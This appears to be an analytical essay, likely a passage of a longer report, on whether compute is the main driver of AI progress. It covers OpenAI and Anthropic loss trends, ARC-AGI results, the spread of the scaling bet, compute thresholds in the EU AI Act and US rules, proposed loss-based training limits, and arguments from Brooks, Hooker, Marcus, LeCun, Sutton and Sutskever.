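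The comparison is not controlled, because OpenAI changed other parts of post-training between GPT-4o and o3, and the reasoning models use far more compute per answer. Pretraining methods may also have improved even though the loss stayed flat. At GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI charged developers a sixth as much for its input text as for GPT-4's, which suggests that it had used better methods to make a cheaper model of the same quality.

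Even so, larger pretraining was probably not the main reason OpenAI's models improved between GPT-4 and late 2025. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) attributes almost all of the improvement to post-training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5. This is much weaker evidence against compute as the main cause, because reinforcement learning and long reasoning also use a great deal of it.

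Open models show a more even division. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, whose pretrained loss anyone can measure. Among models with equal loss, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that pace (35 to 75 percent) didn't depend on lower loss. Compute accounts for only part of the other half, since better data and algorithms also lower the loss.

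### The steep fall of 2026

Early in 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) described growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall". OpenAI's losses were falling slowly then, which explains the concern, but they later began to fall faster. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the losses and found that they fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI has since reached a loss below 0.8, and Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

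Much of the factor of seven comes from how little the loss fell in the years before 2026. GPT-4 came out at most a year after the first GPT-3.5 models, and the loss fell by 0.08 between them, about half the drop that the 2026 rate would produce in a year. The slow line averages that drop with nearly three years of almost no change.

It is also hard to convert the fall into compute without knowing how much of the loss is irreducible. With the exponent from the corrected Chinchilla formula, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 5 times as much effective compute if the irreducible loss is 0.3, and about 40 times as much if it is 0.6. Even the right figure would not show how much of the fall came from larger training runs. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) asked for a graph with training FLOP instead of dates on the horizontal axis.

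One explanation for the sudden change is that several years of work took effect together. The pseudonymous *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. On this account, the company fixed its problems with large training runs, applied the improvements it had saved up, and then drew on computing capacity it had been unable to use. Growth in compute and better efficiency would both have contributed, but the delay would have made the change sudden. The change would also be partly temporary, because a backlog can run out.

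The measurement could be misleading. Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test text is small. Newer models train on more code, so they could improve on code faster than on other text. Ivanov's results make this less worrying, because in open models the relation between loss and capability was much the same for code, web pages and other material.

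OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for this. If the new tokens were 10 percent longer, a loss of 0.90 per new token would equal 0.82 per old token, and GPT-4o would have been a clear improvement on GPT-4. That might explain part of the flat stretch, but not the fall two years later.

The delay explains the timing best and fits what people at OpenAI have said, but it does not establish how much of the fall in loss came from extra compute. It is also unclear why two indexes of capability did not rise faster when the loss began to fall faster. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative suggestion that models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens. For example, if a model with a lower loss gains less from long reasoning,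 its overall score could stay on the old trend.

### Anthropic's curve and its compute

Loss also falls across Anthropic's models, from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal ones. Kaplan warns against comparing the two companies' loss levels, because each company uses its own test data and units. But as with OpenAI's models, capability sometimes rose with little change in loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the capability index. The larger gain came with 3.7, Anthropic's first model with a long reasoning mode. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

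Anthropic also disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. That is less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, released in 2025. Companies with smaller training runs can therefore overtake those with larger ones, and algorithms, data and post-training must account for the difference.

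METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 investigating whether the company's progress had sped up. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR concluded models were improving at about twice the previous pace on well-defined tasks, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI helping with the research. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

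If the pace of AI progress has doubled while computing power kept growing at its old rate, computing power's share of that progress has fallen. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that such a doubling would require software efficiency to grow about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. That range implies that computing power supplied between a third and a half of the growth in effective compute before the doubling, and would supply only a sixth to a quarter after it.

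*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration could be the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI saw a year earlier. The public scores fit this explanation well, but METR saw internal evidence that outsiders cannot check.

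### ARC-AGI before and after reasoning models

François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019 to test whether a program can work out a new rule rather than recall something from its training. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover.

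| Version | Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4.5 | early 2025 | about 10% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3, early version | December 2024 | 76% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | the same, with 172 times the compute per puzzle | December 2024 | 88% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | May 2025 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 96% |
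| ARC-AGI-3 | best models at launch | March 2026 | under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% |

The scores on the first version come from ARC Prize, which runs the tests. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) gives o3's later score, and *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives the launch scores. Zvi Mowshowitz reported the November results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

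GPT-4 was trained with about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, but GPT-4o, which had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, solved only one puzzle in twenty. An early version of o3, also with almost the same loss, solved three-quarters. It had practised on public examples of the puzzles, which probably helped. When it used 172 times as much compute per puzzle, it made half as many errors.

Part of this gain was available without reinforcement learning. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had GPT-4o write about 8,000 short programs for each puzzle and kept those that gave the right result on the examples. This solved half of a public set of puzzles, which may have been easier than the official set. The pretrained model could evidently produce good rules, but it needed many tries and a way to check the results.

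o3's score of 3 percent on the second version shows that it had learned something narrower than its first result suggested. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 96 percent 18 months later, but it had both a much lower loss and more post-training, so we can't tell from the score which mattered more. The program around a model also affects its score. Astra scored 100 percent on the third version, instead of 70, with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

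### Why the idea came before the scaling

Reinforcement learning and written reasoning were both familiar before o1, and they correspond closely to the learning and search in Sutton's essay. But the small amount of computing power behind the early results suggests that reasoning models were not simply more scaling. Even if DeepSeek's chips had run at their full rated speed, the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero would have used about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a fiftieth of what GPT-4's training used. OpenAI could easily have paid for such a run in 2023, but it lacked a working method, and perhaps a pretrained model good enough at mathematics and code to start from.

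Reasoning models are best described as a new idea that made scaling useful again, as Monte Carlo tree search was in Go. With GPT-4.5, scaling up pretraining alone had brought modest gains. The new method used little compute at first, but within a year companies were using as much for it as for pretraining. It also depended on earlier scaling, because a model that never solves a problem can't learn from practising it.

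The gains are largest where developers can check answers automatically. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. On the fourth, based on unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, a single straight line fitted the whole period best. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such tasks.

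## How scaling became a plan for laboratories, investors and governments

Companies could move so much compute into reinforcement learning within a year because they already had the chips and the investors, and were used to planning around scale. Ten years earlier, few researchers believed in planning this way. The belief spread from a small group, many of them at OpenAI, and now shapes budgets and laws as well as experiments.

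### An early bet at OpenAI

Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the AlexNet paper, was already arguing for scale a year before he helped found OpenAI. In a conference talk on translation in December 2014, he promised on a slide that "success is guaranteed" for anyone who trains a very big neural network on a large dataset.

Accounts of what people said inside OpenAI come mostly from later interviews. Dario Amodei, who worked there until 2020 and then co-founded Anthropic, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that Sutskever had told him early on that the models "just want to learn". On the same podcast in 2026, Amodei described a note he wrote in 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He said GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote it, but OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018, so either the year or the detail about GPT-1 must be wrong.

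By Amodei's account, the note made much the same argument as Sutton's essay, that clever new techniques matter little and only about seven things matter a lot. Despite its name, the hypothesis was never that compute alone was enough. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* lists the first few of the seven as compute, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, and the length of training. The others were a training goal that keeps working at any scale and ways to keep the calculation numerically stable.

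The written records from the time are mostly about money. In December 2018, OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk wrote in an email that the project needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI later published the email during a legal dispute. In March 2019 OpenAI announced that it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff, more than it could raise as a charity. It created a "capped-profit" company, whose first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. That July, Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider (OpenAI, 2019). In *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*, Vanian (2019) called even this "petty cash" compared with what the laboratory expected to need.

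OpenAI changed its structure in the same week that Sutton published his essay, ten months before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws. The bet rested on experience with earlier systems. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that he and his colleagues were among the first to recognise scaling laws, in 2019 and 2020. Researchers at Baidu had published similar curves in 2017, but OpenAI was the first to risk a company on them.

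GPT-3, released in 2020, made the bet on scaling visible to outsiders. It had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and nearly the same design, and its loss stayed close to the curve that OpenAI had fitted to much smaller models. It could also learn tasks from a few examples in its prompt, without further training. The independent writer Gwern Branwen argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that a few people had predicted this and most researchers had dismissed the idea. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once a network design can be scaled up, training larger versions is enough to produce increasingly sophisticated behaviour. Branwen thought that Google's laboratories had more money and staff than OpenAI but lacked its conviction about scaling.

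The scaling hypothesis goes further than a scaling law because it makes claims about a model's abilities, while a scaling law predicts only its loss. In 2020, the main evidence for those claims was GPT-3.

### What a formula does for an organisation

Suppose a laboratory wants to spend $100 million on a training run. It can first train three smaller models, using a ten-thousandth, a thousandth and a hundredth of the compute, for about $1.1 million in total. If the losses fall on a smooth curve, the team can tell its board what loss the large run should reach. A manager can then defend the budget before anyone spends it, which is rarely possible in research. Once the large run has started, a loss above the prediction suggests a bug.

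Teams with very different jobs can also use the formula to compare their work. If ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.05, then a data team that lowers it by 0.01 has matched about a 1.6-fold increase in compute. Engineers who make the chips run 20 percent faster have contributed a 1.2-fold increase. In a conversation about GPT-4.5 that OpenAI published in 2025, staff said they joked that a model "is its monorepo loss", meaning its loss on the company's own code.

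Anthropic made a version of the same argument to investors. In a document that TechCrunch obtained in 2023, the company planned a model ten times as capable as the best then available, and estimated that this would take about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and $1 billion over 18 months. It also predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. A scaling law can support the estimate of compute, but it doesn't define what "ten times as capable" means, and it can't be used to predict whether rivals will catch up. DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 only four months after OpenAI announced its own, o1.

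Sutskever made a similar point in a November 2025 interview. He said that companies love scaling because it is a low-risk way to invest, whereas nobody can be sure that money spent on research will produce an idea.

### Is the forecast self-fulfilling?

Long before this, the chip industry had organised itself around a forecast, Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. A new generation of chips needs new machines, materials and tests, which different companies make. Each would be foolish to invest if the others were not going to be ready. From the early 1990s the industry published roadmaps that set out what every supplier would have to achieve and by when.

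Moore said in 1996 that his law had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, since every company knew that it would fall behind if it did not keep to the law's schedule. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated that keeping up the doubling had come to require 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Moore's law includes a timetable, so an industry can make it come true by trying harder. A scaling law for loss only relates an amount of compute to a result. Investors' confidence can't change that relation, but it can affect how soon somebody buys the compute. The growth of training compute since 2020 is therefore partly self-fulfilling, because companies bought chips expecting better models, and better models then attracted money for more chips.

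A plan can fail even when its backers are confident in it. Developers spent large sums following Kaplan's recipe, which turned out to be wrong. Japan's Fifth Generation project also did not produce the abilities people had hoped for, despite having a national plan behind it.

Belief in scaling probably affects how it compares with its alternatives. Engineers have spent years making transformers work at large sizes, and a rival design that never gets this attention will look worse than it is. Sara Hooker, then at Google, described a related effect in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), arguing that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software. Compute explains much of the improvement since 2020 partly because companies chose to increase it so much, and nobody knows what the same money would have achieved if spent on other research.

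### Universities and the narrowing of research

The strategy moved the largest experiments out of universities. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, found that companies built 11 percent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 percent in 2021. By 2021, company models had on average 29 times as many parameters as academic ones. The share of new American PhDs in AI who went to companies also rose, from about 21 percent in 2004 to almost 70 percent in 2020.

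Khandelwal and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 academic researchers and found that 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Through careful engineering, they also trained a language model with a billion parameters on four graphics chips in 18 days. That took about 1.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP by the 6ND rule. At the same speed, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take around 2,700 years.

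Universities can still find improvements that show up in small models, such as FlashAttention, which came largely from Stanford. It is much harder for them to discover an improvement that helps only at large scale, because it looks useless in their experiments. They also can't easily check what companies report about their largest models.

Research topics have narrowed as well, though it is harder to say how much scaling caused this. In *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), Klinger and colleagues found that the diversity of topics in AI papers had stopped growing, and that company researchers concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and compute. A field may also narrow because it has found something that works. But Sutskever, who had done as much as anyone to promote scaling, complained in 2025 that it had "sucked out all the air in the room" and left the field with more companies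 than ideas.

### Compute thresholds in law

Governments adopted compute as a measure because it is easy to count and developers know how much they will use before training begins. Few companies can afford the largest runs, so a threshold also spares other developers the paperwork. Caputo adds that scaling laws seemed to let regulators predict roughly what a new model would be able to do.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is presumed to carry "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order set its main threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, with another for data centres capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP again in a law, SB 53, later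 that year. GPT-4, at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, is above the European threshold and below the American one.

Caputo argued in January 2025 that nearly every such rule depends on the assumption that larger pretraining runs are the main source of new abilities, and that reasoning models had undermined this assumption. For example, DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a third of the European threshold. The reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1-Zero added very little to this, so a regulator who looked only at compute would have seen almost no difference between the two models.

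The European law can avoid this problem because the Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities. Caputo expected the threshold to matter more in practice, because officials with limited staff need a way to decide which models to examine. OpenAI's pretraining has since improved quickly again, but his point about post-training still holds.

Stronger evidence came from Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models had stayed below 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), that figure includes reinforcement learning, so counting post-training would not have put those models above the threshold. backslashN worried that international agreements based on monitoring large computer clusters might miss dangerous models. One reply was that the disclosure covers only most of the models, and that the most powerful ones may well have used more.

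IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who had worked with Kaplan on the 2020 study, attributed much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms. McCandlish said that a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs could miss capable models. Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed 10<sup>25</sup> instead, although it thinks the change would affect its own models more than most. McCandlish also wants rules to consider what models can do and how much they speed up AI research.

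Lowering the threshold helps for only a limited time. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 2.8-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets a little over two years of progress. At the 10-fold yearly rate given as most likely in Epoch AI's newsletter, the same cut offsets one year.

### Limits based on loss

Pachocki proposed a different measure, loss, when he published OpenAI's figures in November 2026. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and stay within them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One milestone might be a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He expects new transformative abilities once the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. At its 2026 rate of decline, OpenAI's loss would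 fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months. OpenAI has tracked this measure since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

Loss has one clear advantage over compute because it reflects better algorithms and data as well as larger training runs. A limit on loss would cover an Anthropic model that reached a low loss with too little compute to meet a compute threshold.

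Comparing losses between companies is harder. Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026) notes that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 80. If one company's program divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 125, the losses per token are 0.80 and 0.64, and a limit of 0.70 would stop only the second model. Dividing the total error by the number of characters would solve this if the companies used the same test text, which they don't yet do.

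A company could also make its loss worse on purpose. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one, such as a change in the training goal that happens to raise the loss.

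Kaplan objects mainly that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. He also fears that companies held back in pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this kind of training. The company has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on his post. Kaplan would therefore also track finished models' overall ability, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they accelerate AI research.

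Ivanov estimated, from the improvement among open models with equal loss, that a limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress if the leading companies' models behaved the same way. They might not, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would have more reason to work on everything else.

Unused ideas would also pile up. If algorithms became three times as efficient during a year-long limit, a company could apply all the improvements on the day the limit ended and train a model that would previously have needed three times as much compute. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss because it would gain time, but they would prefer one that also slowed the search for better algorithms.

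## The arguments over whether compute is the only consistent driver

The claim that compute is the only consistent driver of AI progress means that no other input has brought progress in every period and every field. This is a stronger claim than companies and governments need to plan around compute, which they can do even if other things drive progress too. Critics have offered at least six arguments against it, and defenders have three good ones in its favour.

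### Human design inside the winning systems

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay about a week later in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He argues that every successful system so far has needed a great deal of human ingenuity, and that methods that remove one kind of human work usually create another. He concludes that compute alone has never produced a successful system, and that a fair comparison of methods would count everything they require, including people's work.

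Brooks's first example is convolution, which researchers built into image networks so that they could recognise an object anywhere in a picture. He thought that a network would need many times more computation to learn this from examples. Another example is colour. People know that stop signs are red and see them as red in almost any light, but a network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Engineers could build in a stage that corrects for lighting, or people could collect and label enough pictures for the network to learn the correction. Brooks says it is "sleight of hand" to claim that the second option does without human knowledge, because people put that knowledge into the labels.

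Convolution was easier to replace than Brooks expected. In 2020 researchers at Google tested a transformer that cuts a picture into patches and has very few built-in assumptions about images. It did worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on about a million pictures, but when trained on 300 million it did slightly better than the best convolutional networks and used less compute. People still had to invent the transformer and take the 300 million pictures, so the result undermines Brooks's example more than his premises.

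His argument does little to weaken the general-methods claim, since a transformer contains hardly any knowledge about pictures and also works for text. It is a more serious problem for the claim that compute is the only consistent driver, because human ingenuity has also contributed in every period. A defender could answer that there have always been clever people, so cleverness can't explain why progress sped up, but the amount of research has also grown enormously.

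### Ideas that suited the hardware

Hooker argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that ideas win because they suit the available chips and software. If that is right, the methods that won may not have been the best ones, and the kind of compute may have mattered more than the amount.

In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two such cores and four graphics chips. By contrast, capsule networks, a design meant to cope better with rotated objects, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics chips, which manufacturers have optimised for multiplying large tables of numbers. A new generation of chips costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that already have customers.

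Much of this history also supports the other side. Hooker's main example is neural networks, which waited decades for suitable hardware, as one would expect if compute was the missing ingredient. Hooker also concedes that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different chips. *The Hardware Lottery* therefore shows that operations on different machines are not interchangeable, but it doesn't identify a better method that failed because of hardware. The lottery also isn't entirely random. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can influence chip design by writing algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available, which helps create a market for it.

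### Are returns to scale weakening?

Hooker returned to the subject in 2025 with *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, arguing that more compute does not reliably produce more ability, because smaller models now routinely beat bigger ones. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* gives two of Hooker's examples. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. Hooker found the same trend in two years of entries to a public ranking of open models.

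These comparisons use model size, which is a poor measure of compute. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters as the small Llama 3, but Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND rule, Falcon took only about five times as much compute. BLOOM's developers used 366 billion tokens, so BLOOM took about half as much compute as the small Llama 3. Llama 3 still outperformed Falcon with about a fifth of the compute, which must be due to better data and methods, and that counts against the claim that compute is the only consistent driver. It doesn't show that returns to compute are weakening, because testing that would require increasing compute while keeping the method the same.

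*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that compute spent on answering will have diminishing returns too. It assumes that a developer can trade training compute for answering compute at a fixed rate, for example by halving one and doubling the other. Exponential growth in either would then bring ever smaller gains, though the paper acknowledges that very long reasoning might be qualitatively different.

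Scaling laws have included diminishing returns from the start. Each improvement takes more compute than the last, but compute can remain the main driver as long as it grows exponentially. OpenAI's losses also fell faster in 2026 than in the years before, which is hard to reconcile with a slow death of scaling, although outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from larger training runs.

### Selection, reverse causation and necessity

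Historians tend to write about the methods that worked. Suppose researchers tried 40 methods that could use more compute, and 6 succeeded. A history of only those 6 would suggest that adding compute always works, although only 15 percent of the methods succeeded. Sutton chose his four cases in 2019, when he already knew which methods had succeeded, and he didn't include exhaustive theorem proving or the Fifth Generation project.

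Nielsen describes a second kind of selection. Pocket calculators and operating systems rely on rules that people wrote, but nobody counts them as AI. If a problem stops counting as AI once an ordinary program solves it, methods based on human understanding can never get credit for progress in AI. Nielsen thought neural networks would not routinely build operating systems for decades, if ever. That now looks too cautious, since Genewein and colleagues report that AI moved Bun, a software project with 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The result, though, is still an ordinary program that runs on explicit rules.

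Answering the selection argument requires evidence from after Sutton made his claim. Language models are a better test than AlphaZero, which Buchanan (2026), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026*, calls a "clean natural experiment" because it learned without human strategy and surpassed programs built on expertise. AlphaZero appeared before Sutton's essay and differed from those programs in method as well as compute. Sutton's cases did not include written text, and GPT-3 later improved greatly on GPT-2 with nearly the same design. This supports the general-methods claim, but it supports the only-driver claim less strongly because the amount of training text also grew.

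The argument from reverse causation is that success attracts money and money buys compute, so compute and ability would rise together even if something else had caused each success. Ilya Sutskever gave some examples that fit this argument in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. AlexNet's team used two graphics chips, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, while the enormous spending came later.

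Controlled experiments rule out the extreme version of this argument. When Belle searched deeper, or when Kaplan's team trained larger models, the additional compute came before the improvement. Patel pointed out that the transformer became famous only after people had confirmed its value with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. Causation evidently runs in both directions. A cheap demonstration attracts money, which researchers then spend on testing how far the idea can go.

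The necessity argument is harder to answer. Every AI system needs compute, but that may not explain why an advance came when it did. Hooker compares breakthroughs to the happy families at the start of *Anna Karenina*, because several things have to go right and a single missing one is enough for failure. On this view, compute is no more the driver of progress than anything else that was always necessary.

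Oxygen is a misleading comparison in one respect, because its supply hardly changes, whereas compute grew by many powers of ten. When everything else was already in place, the arrival of enough compute does explain the timing of an advance, as roughly happened in 2010, when Cireşan and colleagues set their record on handwritten digits with an old method and old data. But in Go in 2006 the missing ingredient was an idea, and for photographs it was in large part labelled pictures. The necessity argument therefore succeeds against the claim that compute is the only consistent driver, unless defenders of that claim can show that the ideas and the data were themselves held up by a lack of compute.

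### The case for compute

The simplest argument in favour is that in chess, speech and vision, methods that used more compute eventually replaced methods built on expertise. These fields have little in common, so if one cause was present in all of them, it is the natural explanation.

However, these fields are less independent than they look. Since 2012 most of them have adopted the same few inventions, often made by the same people and run on the same chips, so the spread of neural networks may be closer to one success than to five. There are also exceptions. Nielsen quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who attributes rapid progress in protein folding and some areas of physics to combining machine learning with knowledge of the subject, such as symmetries. Rezende thinks Sutton's lesson applies more where such knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

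A second argument is that when an old idea fails on slow machines and later succeeds on fast ones, compute made the difference. Hooker dates backpropagation to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and the 1980s, and notes that researchers were already calling for massively parallel hardware in the early 1980s. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton described AlphaGo as largely a scaled-up version of TD-Gammon, a much earlier program that learned to play backgammon about as well as the best human players.

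But the old ideas rarely returned unchanged. AlexNet needed new artificial neurons and a way to keep it from memorising its training images, and Sutton himself says AlphaGo searched in a new way. Faster machines also didn't revive every old idea, since compute may determine when an idea becomes practical but doesn't make a poor idea good. Programs for logical reasoning run far faster than they once did, though graphics chips suit them much less well than they suit neural networks, and Cyc still needed people to type in its facts.

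Defenders can also argue that new ideas matter because they let developers use more compute. Patel and Han compare early models to sailboats, which can carry only a little carefully chosen training data, and recent ones to container ships, which are not necessarily faster but can carry almost anything. The argument assumes that most algorithmic progress consists of building models that can use more data.

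Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind generally credit scaling for AI's recent success, but they argue that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently, for example by learning which possibilities to ignore. They write that brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic problem, including chess, however much compute it gets. Alpha-beta pruning and AlphaGo's networks fit both explanations, scaling and more efficient search, because they saved compute and also made additional compute more useful.

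### Marcus and LeCun on the limits of scaling

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, wrote in March 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall. In April 2024 he argued that language models had reached diminishing returns. A 2025 commentary in Fortune similarly described the belief in scaling as a presumption underlying almost the whole industry. It quoted Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025.

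No such AI existed by Musk's date, but the prediction that progress would hit a wall has been less accurate than his. By late 2026, according to Genewein and colleagues, AI had proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, can break down in finite time. It had also found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. Marcus was more accurate about pretraining, which probably contributed little to the improvement of OpenAI's models between GPT-4 and late 2025.

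Yann LeCun, who pioneered convolutional networks, has given a mathematical reason to expect a limit. If a model can't recover from a mistake, every token of a long answer has to be right, like every step of a long task. With one mistake per thousand tokens, a 10,000-token answer would be correct about once in 22,000 attempts. The arithmetic is right, but later models do notice and correct mistakes, and they now finish far longer work than this calculation implies they could.

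Another of LeCun's points has held up better. He observes that a teenager can learn to drive with about ten hours of practice, whereas models need vast numbers of examples. Sutskever's partial explanation is that evolution may have given people excellent vision. He doesn't think this explains why people also learn mathematics and programming from so few examples, since their ancestors did neither.

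### Sutton and Sutskever in 2025

Sutton is not convinced that large language models follow the lesson of his essay, though many people cite it as a reason to build larger ones. In the 2025 interview he said that they use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", because they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, as other methods overtook earlier knowledge-based systems.

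Patel suggested that a model could learn first from text and then from experience. Sutton replied that researchers could always have combined the two, but that in practice starting from human knowledge had turned out badly because people became attached to it.

The results of 2026 suggest that he was too pessimistic about this combination. The best systems start with human text, practise on problems with checkable answers, and produce mathematics nobody had written before. His objection allows for some of this, because he considers mathematics a special case, closer to planning, in which a program can work out the consequences of its assumptions without observing the world. He also thinks an intelligent system has to keep learning while it works, and Genewein and colleagues describe today's models as having fixed parameters once training ends. But models have become much better at working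 out unfamiliar rules within a single task, as their scores in the ARC-AGI-3 games show.

Sutskever's change of emphasis is more striking, because he had promised success to anyone who trained a big enough network on enough data. He now divides the recent past into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He told Patel that the next age is one of research again, "just with big computers". He thinks a hundred times more scale would make a difference but not transform everything, because models generalise much worse than people. He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a less successful career than a talented classmate who practised for 100.

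Both of his ages found some support the following year, when OpenAI's loss fell steeply again, apparently after two years of research and with more compute than before. Sutskever had anticipated that such a case would be hard to classify. If developers find a more productive way to train models on the computers they have, he asked, "Is this scaling or is it just using your resources?"

### A version of the claim that evidence could refute

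The claim that compute is the only consistent driver of progress is impossible to refute if its defenders can count every useful idea as a way of using compute. A critic could equally count every new data centre as a way of using the transformer. Neither relabelling is evidence of what would have happened with the same ideas and slower computers.

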